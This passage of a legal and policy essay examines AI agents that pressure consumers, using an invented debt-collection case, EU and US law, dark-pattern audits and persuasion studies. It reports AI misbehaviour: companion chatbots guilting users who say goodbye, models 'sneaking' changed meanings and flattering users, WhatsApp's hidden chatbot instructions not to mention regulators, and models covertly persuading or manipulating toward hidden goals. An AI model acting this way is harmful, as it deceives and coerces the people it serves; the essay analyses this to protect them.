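On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a new law, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply twelve months after it entered into force. The 2005 directive remains the law until then.

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the substance of the rules on aggressive practices would carry over. The main change would be from a directive, which each EU country had to write into its own legislation, to a regulation, which would apply directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) identifies enforcement as the more important reason for this change, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly.

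The Commission could then act against widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a lender with a turnover of €1 billion, that is up to €60 million. When national authorities pursue a case together, each country would have to set its maximum fine at 4 per cent or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

Article 10 would forbid businesses to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer or data-protection law. Article 10 would apply to any business with an online interface, including a lender with a chat window in its app. A phone call from an AI agent might not count as an online interface, so the rules on aggressive practices would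 probably remain the main protection against such calls.

An annex would also ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*). The list also includes false claims that stock is running low and pre-ticked extras (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A blacklist makes enforcement easier because a regulator needs to prove only that a company used a banned design, not how it affected an average consumer. If the ban on repeated attempts covers conversations as well as pop-ups, an agent that keeps asking after a clear "no" could be much easier to challenge.

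The Commission estimates that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year and that more than 80 per cent of popular shopping websites and apps use them (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). These estimates come from the institution proposing the Digital Fairness Act. They cover online markets generally, so they do not show how often AI agents pressure people.

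#### Who counts as vulnerable

The 2005 directive describes vulnerable consumers by their infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal would add anyone affected by a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a phrase taken from the directive's list of factors for identifying aggressive practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

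The new wording is broader than the old, but it may still miss many people under pressure. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, points out that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds, and that companies can detect such states and adapt to them. A borrower who understands her position may still accept bad terms because she will lose a flat if she refuses. Since her judgement is sound, she might not count as vulnerable under the proposal.

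Article 13 would protect some vulnerable people from personalised prices, but only if the prices were reasonably likely to cause harm and the business knew "with reasonable certainty" that the person was vulnerable or a minor. Businesses would not have to process extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives a lender a reason to avoid recording that a borrower is desperate, even if its software has learnt to offer such borrowers worse terms.

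#### Agents that act for the consumer

The proposal's rules on AI agents mostly concern software that acts for consumers, such as an assistant that buys groceries. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would make the provider ask the consumer at first use whether she wants to approve every contract, approve only some, such as those above a certain price, or let the software act alone. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, it would have to disclose this and get her approval whichever option she chose.

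This rule is sensible because an assistant that earns commission from a seller has a conflict of interest. But Article 26 excludes financial services, and it also does not govern an agent that works openly for the other side. A borrower negotiating with a lender's agent would probably have to rely on other rules for protection, whether she uses her own software or negotiates alone.

#### What critics want changed

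Sibony and colleagues think the act's title is misleading, since it would regulate unfair practices in shops and on doorsteps as well as online. Their more practical objection is that the Commission could add new digital practices to the blacklists without legislation, but could not update the other entries this way. They would let the Commission update the blacklists in full. This matters for AI agents because a new pressure tactic might spread through telephone calls before anyone builds it into a website.

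Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the blacklist but thinks the act leaves too much work to users. For addictive features such as autoplay, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt businesses. She compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made the right to refuse hard to use. Her objection is strong where a company controls the default, since the company can choose which setting takes the least effort to keep.

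Other early commentators differ mainly in how much they expect from the Digital Fairness Act. Meineck (2026) complains in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that it is too soft on addictive design and personalised advertising. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of researchers' comments, provided that authorities enforce the Act consistently.

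Enforcement will depend on evidence that companies hold. In a February 2026 position paper, European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) asked for rules that would make companies keep design logs and run fairness tests. Such a log could show whether a lender kept a warning in its agent's instructions because it informed borrowers or because it made more of them give up their disputes. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) attributes manipulative design to business incentives and to companies' advantages in power and information. If this is right, removing ten known designs will help, but companies will still have reasons to invent others.

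### Why the AI Act rarely applies

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and exploitative AI systems since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to decide. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

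The ban on manipulation does not cover most uses of leverage, because an agent that truthfully states the consequences of refusing does not need a hidden or deceptive technique. The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies better to a desperate borrower. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system targeting advertisements for predatory financial products at people in dire financial situations. But a borrower who gives up a $300 dispute with an expected value of $150 has probably not suffered significant harm.

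A regulator could argue that the harm becomes significant when the agent does the same thing to 100,000 borrowers. The article mentions harm to groups, which gives the argument some support, but it is uncertain whether many small losses add up to significant harm. The threshold makes sense for a ban that carries fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, since without it an ordinary sales tactic might breach the ban. But it leaves most pressured agreements to consumer law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) similarly notes that chatbots and customer-service assistants face few obligations under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. The act does require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but knowing this does not reduce what people stand to lose by refusing.

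### American law on unfair and abusive practices

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU test for exploiting a position of power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can amount to substantial injury, so this test is better suited to an agent that takes a little from each of many borrowers than the AI Act is.

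For financial products, a 2010 federal law also bans abusive practices, which is the closest the law comes to a test of power. A practice is abusive if, among other things, a company takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests in choosing or using the product. A borrower cannot take her existing debt to another lender, so she has an obvious argument that she cannot protect her interests. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a policy statement that supported such arguments, but it withdrew the statement in May 2025 and has sharply cut back its enforcement. The statute has not changed, and state officials can also enforce it.

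Most of the recent American cases on dark patterns have concerned subscriptions. In the largest, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

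Amazon's settlement over Prime shows that American law can impose very large costs for obtaining consent badly. But the case was about how Amazon designed its screens, and a shopper who declined Prime lost only the membership. A lender's agent may present its terms clearly and still get agreement because the borrower fears what the lender will do next.

The FTC also issued a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The court did not decide whether such a rule would be lawful. The FTC started again in early 2026 by asking for public comments. In the meantime it relies on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, the statute behind the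 Amazon case, which requires sellers to disclose the terms, get express informed consent before charging people, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Many states also have cancellation laws.

American credit-reporting law may do more for a borrower who disputes a debt. A lender that knows she disputes the information can still report it, but must tell the credit bureau about the dispute. An agent that threatens to report the debt without mentioning the dispute is therefore threatening something the lender is not allowed to do, and may also be deceiving her.

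### Testing the borrower's settlement under EU law

If the borrower in the invented case lives in the EU, the 2005 directive covers the call. The Court of Justice held in *Gelvora* (2017) that a company collecting consumer debts must follow it. The directive also covers decisions about whether to pay or to use a contractual right, so it should apply to her decision to drop the dispute.

The lender is in a position of power because it controls both the plan and the report to the credit bureau. It used that position to apply pressure by making both depend on her dropping the dispute.

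The lender's best defence is that the borrower knew what she was doing. The definition of undue influence refers to an *informed* decision, and a borrower who knows exactly what will happen if she refuses seems to be informed. Read literally, the definition might never cover a clear and truthful threat. The examples in *Orange Polska* suggest otherwise, because a courier who warns a customer about a penalty is also telling him what will happen if he refuses. The more plausible reading is that pressure can prevent someone from properly considering information she already has. The defence would still be fairly strong if the agent had explained the dispute's likely value and given the borrower a week to decide, but weak if it had demanded an answer before the end of the call.

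The recording could supply facts relevant to several of the directive's factors. One polite call is not very persistent, but nine would be. Being two payments behind is common and may not be grave enough to impair anyone's judgement. If she told the agent that she was about to lose a flat and it then repeated the warning about her credit record, the lender would find it harder to deny that it exploited her situation. If a law or contract term barred the report during a dispute, that would also count heavily against the lender, because the agent would have threatened something the lender could not legally do.

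She would then have to address causation, which depends on the average consumer. Suppose the lender offers the same settlement to 200 borrowers with similar disputes, and its agent mentions the credit bureau to a random half of them. If 70 of the 100 who hear the warning drop their disputes, compared with 40 of the other 100, the warning probably changed about 30 decisions. A regulator could use that result against the practice without identifying the 30 borrowers. The borrower's own claim for compensation would be harder, since she might have been one of the 40 or so who would have accepted without the warning.

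On the original facts, she has a better case here than under duress, because she can win even if the report would have been lawful. Whether she would win depends mostly on how much time and explanation the agent gave her. Since 2022, EU countries have had to offer consumers harmed by unfair practices remedies including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or termination of the contract. Compensation for the lost dispute would probably suit her best, because ending the settlement could also end the repayment plan.

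## Checking the interface and the conversation for dark patterns

A recording of the borrower's call shows what the agent said would happen if she refused. It can also show whether the agent used dark patterns to steer her towards accepting. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks on websites and apps, such as letting people subscribe with one click but requiring a long phone call to cancel. An AI agent can use similar tricks in speech.

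### Walking through both answers

An assessor can look for dark patterns by going through the process twice, once to accept and once to refuse, and counting the steps each time. A step is anything the person has to do or answer, such as a click, a form, a question or a wait on hold. Both counts should start when the institution makes its request and end when it has recorded the answer and stopped asking. Otherwise the assessor can miss most of the difference. For example, a cookie banner may show "Accept" beside "Manage settings", so accepting and refusing each seem to take one click, although refusing also requires turning off six switches in the settings.

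The assessor should also write down the exact words of every default, warning, repeated request and claim of urgency. They should check what happens under each default if the person does nothing or hangs up, and whether the institution would really do what each warning describes. A repeated request counts for more if the person had already clearly refused.

An assessor has to come back after the deadline to check a claim of urgency. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, did this with software that revisited shopping websites every four hours for five days. They found 393 countdown timers, of which 157 were deceptive because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out. Someone who doubts that a repayment plan expires on Friday can call on Saturday and ask for it.

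### How each kind of pattern works

Some dark patterns make refusing harder. Obstruction adds work before a person can give the answer she wants, for example by accepting cancellations only by post. Forced action makes her do something unrelated, such as creating an account to complain. Both create leverage because she must spend time or give up information to refuse, and the institution could remove that requirement.

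False urgency and shaming discourage people from refusing without making refusal take more work. A fake deadline exaggerates what they lose by refusing, and a button reading "No thanks, I like paying full price" makes refusing embarrassing. Someone who recognizes that a deadline is fake can ignore it and lose nothing, but they would still have to complete a needlessly long refusal process even if they knew it was designed to wear them down.

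Other designs interfere with a person's understanding or her answer. A trick question may get a "yes" from someone who meant "no", and a pre-ticked box counts silence as agreement. These patterns add little to the burden of refusing, but they weaken the claim that the person agreed at all.

| Pattern | Effect on the person | How an AI agent might do it on a call |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Refusing takes more work | It accepts the plan by voice but sends disputes to a postal address |
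| Forced action | Refusing requires something unrelated | It will not note a refusal until she updates her employment details |
| Nagging | Refusing takes longer and wears her down | It asks again after each "no" |
| False urgency | Refusing looks costlier than it is | It says the plan ends tonight when it does not |
| Shaming | Refusing feels worse | It asks whether she wants to be someone who pays her debts |
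| Hidden information | She does not know what she is giving up | It calls the waiver of her dispute "closing the file" |
| Preselection | Doing nothing counts as agreeing | It says it will set up the plan unless she objects |

Nagging belongs partly to both groups. Each repeated request takes a little of her time, which is a real loss, but nagging probably works mostly by tiring her out.

Mathur and colleagues searched about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the patterns were claims about deadlines, low stock or high demand. Only 37, about 2 per cent, were difficult cancellations or forced sign-ups, the two types they classify as restricting people's choices. These may be rare partly because a shop has little power over customers who can buy elsewhere.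 But their software checked only the text on product, basket and checkout pages, so it may have missed obstacles that people tend to meet later, when they try to leave.

A European Commission study (2023) had very different results. Its mystery shoppers found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps in the EU, and difficult cancellation and forced registration were among the five most common. People who inspect a whole service will find more than software that reads a few pages, and popular sites also seem to use more dark patterns. The definition also affects the count, because nearly every company will have a dark pattern if every design that benefits the company counts as one. An assessor should therefore report which patterns she found and what each did, since readers learn very little from being told only that a service "contains dark patterns".

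### What the experiments found

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They surveyed almost 2,000 American adults about privacy and then offered them an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee. Participants did not know the plan was fictitious when they decided.

The control group could accept or decline. A second group faced mild dark patterns. Its first screen recommended accepting and offered only "other options" besides. Anyone who chose "other options" had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. A third group faced aggressive patterns, which added a confusing final question and screens of information about identity theft that people could not skip for ten seconds.

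The mild patterns raised acceptance of the plan from 11.3 per cent in the control group to 25.8 per cent, and the aggressive ones raised it to 41.9 per cent. Only the aggressive patterns made people angry, so a company that wants to keep its customers has more reason to use the mild ones, which are also easier to miss.

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, some people saw a monthly fee of $8.99 and others $38.99. When the offer used dark patterns, the price made no significant difference to how many people accepted. People weighing the offer should care about a fee four times as high, so this is good evidence that the design drove many of the decisions. It is weaker evidence about spending, because nobody had to pay on the spot.

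The second experiment also tested the patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction raised acceptance the most. Messages telling people to act now did not raise it, although such messages are among the most common tactics on shopping sites. Shops may use them because they are easy to add, or they may work better on people who already want the product.

*A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) supports the main finding. It concludes that experiments agree that these designs significantly alter behaviour, but that the size of the effect varies a great deal. A lender's obstacles may therefore have moved its borrowers by more or less than the 31 points found in the identity-theft study.

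Researchers disagree more about who is susceptible. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were significantly more likely to give in to the mild patterns. For *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (2025), Zac, Huang and colleagues built a fictitious trading platform that sold a financial product and asked buyers for immediate payment. They tested shaming, visual designs that made one option stand out, and obstacles to leaving. They found that people in every group were susceptible, and found only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference.

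The trading platform study was closer to a real purchase, which makes its evidence stronger, but the two teams tested different designs and products, so education may still matter in some settings. Even so, an assessor should not dismiss a complaint just because the borrower has a degree.

Zac and colleagues also found that fewer people went through with the purchase once they had to enter payment details. The extra step seems to have given people a chance to reconsider. A lender that already holds a borrower's card number can take her first instalment as soon as she says "yes", without giving her that chance.

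### When an effective design is not manipulative

A design can change people's choices by helping them decide. If an agent explains that a plan would stop $40 a month in late fees, more borrowers will probably accept it, and some of them will be right to do so. Comparing acceptance rates cannot distinguish those borrowers from the ones the agent misled.

In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much it was worth to them to keep their data from third parties. Each person then chose between two entertainment packages, one of which cost less but sold their data. The discount was always €2.50 smaller than the value the person had put on privacy, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their stated preference. Participants earned more if they chose consistently.

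With a plain design, 38 per cent of choices were inconsistent in this sense. Dark patterns raised the figure to 47 per cent, and hiding the information about data use had the largest effect, at 12 points. Even with the plain design, time pressure raised the rate of inconsistent choices to 45 per cent. This fits the weak results for "act now" messages if people decide worse when they have too little time, and not merely when they are told to hurry. An agent that demands an answer before the call ends gives people too little time.

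Bogliacino and colleagues also tested a remedy in which people saw an on-screen summary of their decision and were asked to confirm or change it. Inconsistent choices stayed at 47 per cent. A lender should therefore get little credit for having its agent read the terms back and ask "Is that correct?" at the end of the call.

In a further experiment, the researchers assigned each person a value for privacy and tested two versions of an emotional, brightly coloured design. Inconsistent choices rose by 18 points when the design promoted the worse package and fell by 15 when it promoted the better one. A regulator who judged the design only by whether it influenced choices would have objected to both versions.

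The method is harder to use on a settlement, because a borrower rarely knows what her dispute is worth. It also has a large background rate of error. If well over a third of people choose inconsistently even when the design is plain, one borrower's bad choice does not show that the design caused it.

### Pressure in conversation

On a call there may be no buttons to compare, so any dark pattern has to be in what the agent says and when. De Freitas and colleagues studied one version in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which covers chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They had a GPT model play the user on six companion apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

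Five of the six apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, 37 per cent of the time on average. The tactics included suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and ignoring the goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used such tactics, so chatbots of this kind can be built without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested similar replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased how much people engaged after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. This matters for judging consent because a companion app has almost no leverage over its users, who lose nothing by closing it, yet a well-timed sentence can keep them there. A lender's agent can use the same sentence with the lender's power behind it.

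*DarkBench* (2025) is a broader test of 660 prompts that might elicit dark patterns from a language model. It has six categories: favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to keep coming back, flattering their beliefs, pretending to be human-like, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing a text's meaning while claiming only to rewrite it). Other AI models scored the replies. Across the 14 models tested, dark patterns appeared in 48 per cent of replies on average, ranging from 13 per cent for flattery to 79 per cent for sneaking.

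Developers have since replaced those 14 models, so the rates do not describe current ones. The categories are also only loosely related to consent. For example, a model that produces harmful content on request has a safety problem, but it has not steered anyone into an agreement. Because each prompt gets a single reply, the test cannot detect an agent that politely repeats a request over several messages. The sneaking category is the most relevant to a settlement, since an agent can similarly change the meaning of a waiver when summarising it.

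### Instructions the user never sees

An agent can also steer someone by leaving things out, and that person has little chance of noticing. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (October 2026) published instructions for an AI chatbot that he and his colleagues at Redact, which sells data-deletion software, had found in the code of the help pages for Meta's WhatsApp. The instructions never appeared on screen.

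One block of instructions covered people who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp would delete the account automatically after a waiting period. It was not to suggest using another phone with an active number, and the instructions added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." A second block applied once a user mentioned lawyers or courts. From then on, the chatbot was to refer the user to a qualified lawyer and not cite privacy laws, even if the user raised them.

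According to Saltman, WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, since fixed. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". The hidden text was gone by 18 October.

The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) notes that Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed them. Most of the 102 hidden blocks, spread over 80 pages, were routine, and a few protected users, such as one instructing the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

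WhatsApp's explanation accounts fairly well for the second block, since a company that has to answer for its chatbot's mistakes, as Air Canada did, has good reason to stop it from interpreting the law. It accounts poorly for the first, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to one.

The chatbot could have obeyed without saying anything false. A locked-out user would have thought that waiting was her only choice. Similarly, a lender could instruct its agent never to mention the complaints procedure to a borrower. Her outside option would be as good as before, but she would decide as though it were worse. An assessor who only listened to the call would hear a polite and accurate agent, so she also needs to see the agent's instructions.

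### Why conversations are harder to inspect

Mathur and colleagues could use software to look for dark patterns because an online shop shows most visitors roughly the same page. An AI agent may say something different to every caller. Suppose it shames borrowers in 1 per cent of calls. An assessor who makes 100 test calls has a 37 per cent chance of never hearing it (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 calls, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the agent shames only borrowers who mention their children, and no test caller mentions any, the assessor will miss it even after 10,000 calls.

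The lender's recordings of real calls are better evidence than test calls, because they cover the people the agent actually spoke to. But there may be a million recordings, so someone has to decide what to search for. It is easy to find words like "tonight" or "last chance", but hard to find a sympathetic remark that the agent makes just after a borrower starts crying.

Pressure can also build up over a conversation in which every sentence is acceptable. "This may affect your credit record" is useful information the first time. By the fourth time, the borrower already knows it, and repeating it only pressures her. A reviewer who scores sentences one at a time will pass all four. Instead, the reviewer should mark the borrower's first clear refusal, then check how many more times the agent asked, whether it offered anything new, and whether it ever accepted the refusal. The same check applies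 across a series of calls.

Tone is also hard to check, because a transcript omits it and reviewers may hear it differently. This is one reason to start by checking steps and repeated requests, on which two reviewers can usually agree. Judging how persuasive the wording was requires trials that compare what people do after hearing different messages.

### Counting the steps in the borrower's call

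Suppose the borrower in the invented case can accept the settlement in one step, by saying "yes", but needs five steps to refuse it and keep her dispute. She must say "no", give a reason, say "no" again after a second warning about the credit bureau, ask where to send her dispute because the agent has not mentioned it, and then post a letter.

Small obstacles to refusing add up. If refusing takes five steps and one borrower in ten gives up at each, only 59 of every 100 who set out to refuse will finish, compared with 90 if there were a single step.

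The count is good evidence that the lender made refusing harder than accepting, and the next check is whether the extra steps were necessary. The letter is the hardest step to defend. If the lender accepts a spoken "yes" on a recorded line as enough to give up a $300 claim, it should accept a spoken refusal too. It might have a better excuse for asking her reason, since the answer could reveal that she needs a smaller payment, but it should record her refusal even if she doesn't give one.

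The count of five steps is a poor measure of how much she loses by refusing. If the steps take her 25 minutes and she values her time at $20 an hour, they cost her about $8, while the dispute is worth $150 on average. The count also leaves out the report to the credit bureau, which could lose her a flat, so a lender could cut refusal to one step and keep nearly all its leverage.

The count also doesn't show why this borrower agreed. If she said "yes" at once, she never met the other four steps, so they could have influenced her only if she expected something like them. If she said "no" twice and gave in when the agent told her to write a letter, the obstruction is a much more likely cause. The recording would show which happened.

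Equal numbers are not always the right aim, either. Giving up a legal claim is harder to reverse than keeping it open for another week, so acceptance should arguably take longer. The system could, for example, send her the terms and ring back two days later. Judged by the count alone, this delay would look like obstruction of the settlement, but it would give her time to find out what the disputed fees were for.

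## Judging evidence of how persuasive AI systems are

A lender accused of pressuring borrowers could cite an experiment in which eight weeks of AI persuasion hardly changed anyone's mind, while a borrower's lawyer could cite another in which AI beat champion debaters. Both experiments are sound, but neither shows how much an agent's arguments matter when people have a lot to lose by refusing.

To decide whether a study bears on a particular agreement, it helps to know what participants lost by refusing. If they lost nothing, the study measured persuasive skill without any leverage. The comparison also matters, because an AI that persuades more people than a leaflet may still persuade fewer than a human caller. Finally, it matters whether the researchers measured beliefs, promises or actions. A borrower may come to think a repayment plan is sensible without signing up, or promise to pay just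 to end the call.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

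The human persuaders included ordinary people, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and debaters by 8.3. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters later returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

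The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

An agent may therefore lose much of this advantage on the telephone. A 294-word message takes about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and most people would interrupt. This is a prediction, because the experiments used only text. It would not apply to an agent that negotiates by text chat.

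The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had made things up. Consent requires accurate information, but a borrower who hears five confident statements about late fees probably can't tell which one is false, so an assessor should check them all against the lender's records.

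The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to the charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

People in these experiments could refuse freely. They could end the chat after the second exchange, and anyone who gave nothing kept the pound. The results are good evidence of persuasive skill, at least for small sums, but they cannot show how the same people would have answered someone who could damage their credit records.

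The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but much less so about signed settlements. A borrower who agrees to give up her dispute is still bound by that agreement after the argument for it has stopped convincing her.

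### Hidden and open persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, while the other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

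Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, those shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden arguments were rare and short. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the group, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was still only about 0.07 standard deviations.

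A lender's collection agent calls the borrower, raises the subject of her debt and openly asks for her agreement. This is closer to the open conversation, so the lender could not fairly cite the small effect of hidden persuasion to defend its agent.

Velez and colleagues also found that users exposed to hidden persuasion were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hidden persuasion, but that reason is much weaker in debt collection, because a borrower can't easily leave her lender.

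Researchers paid participants in these experiments to talk to the AI, and in ordinary life many would have ended the conversation. A borrower may listen for ten minutes because she fears what the lender will do if she hangs up. The lender's leverage then gives its AI agent more time to persuade her, so the effects of leverage and persuasive skill may not simply add up. This is one reason to vary both in the same experiment.

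### Manipulative wording and what it achieves

Unlike those two experiments, the nine studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) were designed to test manipulation. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India about public policies, investments or health supplements, and randomly gave them one of three sources of further information. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics towards a hidden goal. Others talked to the same model with the hidden goal, but it was told not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. The rest read information cards, which also favoured one side.

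Participants then made choices that they believed involved real money. In the policy studies, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could put an extra bonus, $1 in the American version, into the investment strategy they had just chosen, where it might double or halve. In the health studies, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

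| What participants could do with the money | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest it | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Donate it to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Spend it on a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Only the differences between the AI and the cards in the investment task were statistically significant. The effects on belief were often larger. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the hidden goal, 65 per cent switched after talking to the AI with manipulative instructions, 62 per cent after talking to the AI without them and 35 per cent after reading the cards. In the health studies, by contrast, the AI without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

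The comparison with cards makes the investment result hard to interpret. A conversation lets people ask questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this format may have helped participants engage with the technical details of the funds. Some of the ten extra people in every hundred who invested may have done so because they understood the choice better, rather than because the AI misled them. A comparison with a neutral AI adviser would have helped to separate these two groups.

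The researchers used another AI model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet the two versions changed opinions on policy about equally often. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while those that disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources were associated with more.

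These are correlations, and an AI may use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the model that searched for cues matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on deliberately difficult cases. The instruction to manipulate did increase some changes of belief in the finance and health studies. The safest conclusion is that the number of manipulative cues does not reliably predict success. An auditor who finds many cues has good evidence that an agent behaved badly, but still needs other evidence that the cues caused people to agree.

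A low count is even weaker evidence of consent, because the evaluation leaves out coercion. Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion as separate from manipulation and describe it as forcibly restricting someone's choices. They count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. If true, "We will report this debt if you refuse" would probably contain none of the eight cues. An agent could therefore pass the test while repeatedly threatening borrowers. The distinction between coercion and manipulation is reasonable and close to Joseph Raz's, but a lender should not present a good score as evidence that its borrowers agreed freely.

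### Debt collectors with the same lender behind them

An ideal test of what a caller's skill adds when people are penalized for refusing would change only the caller and keep the institution's power the same. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, the revised version of *Better than Human*, using data from a large online consumer lender in China. Whether a human or an AI called, the lender charged the same late fees and reported borrowers who had not paid after ninety days.

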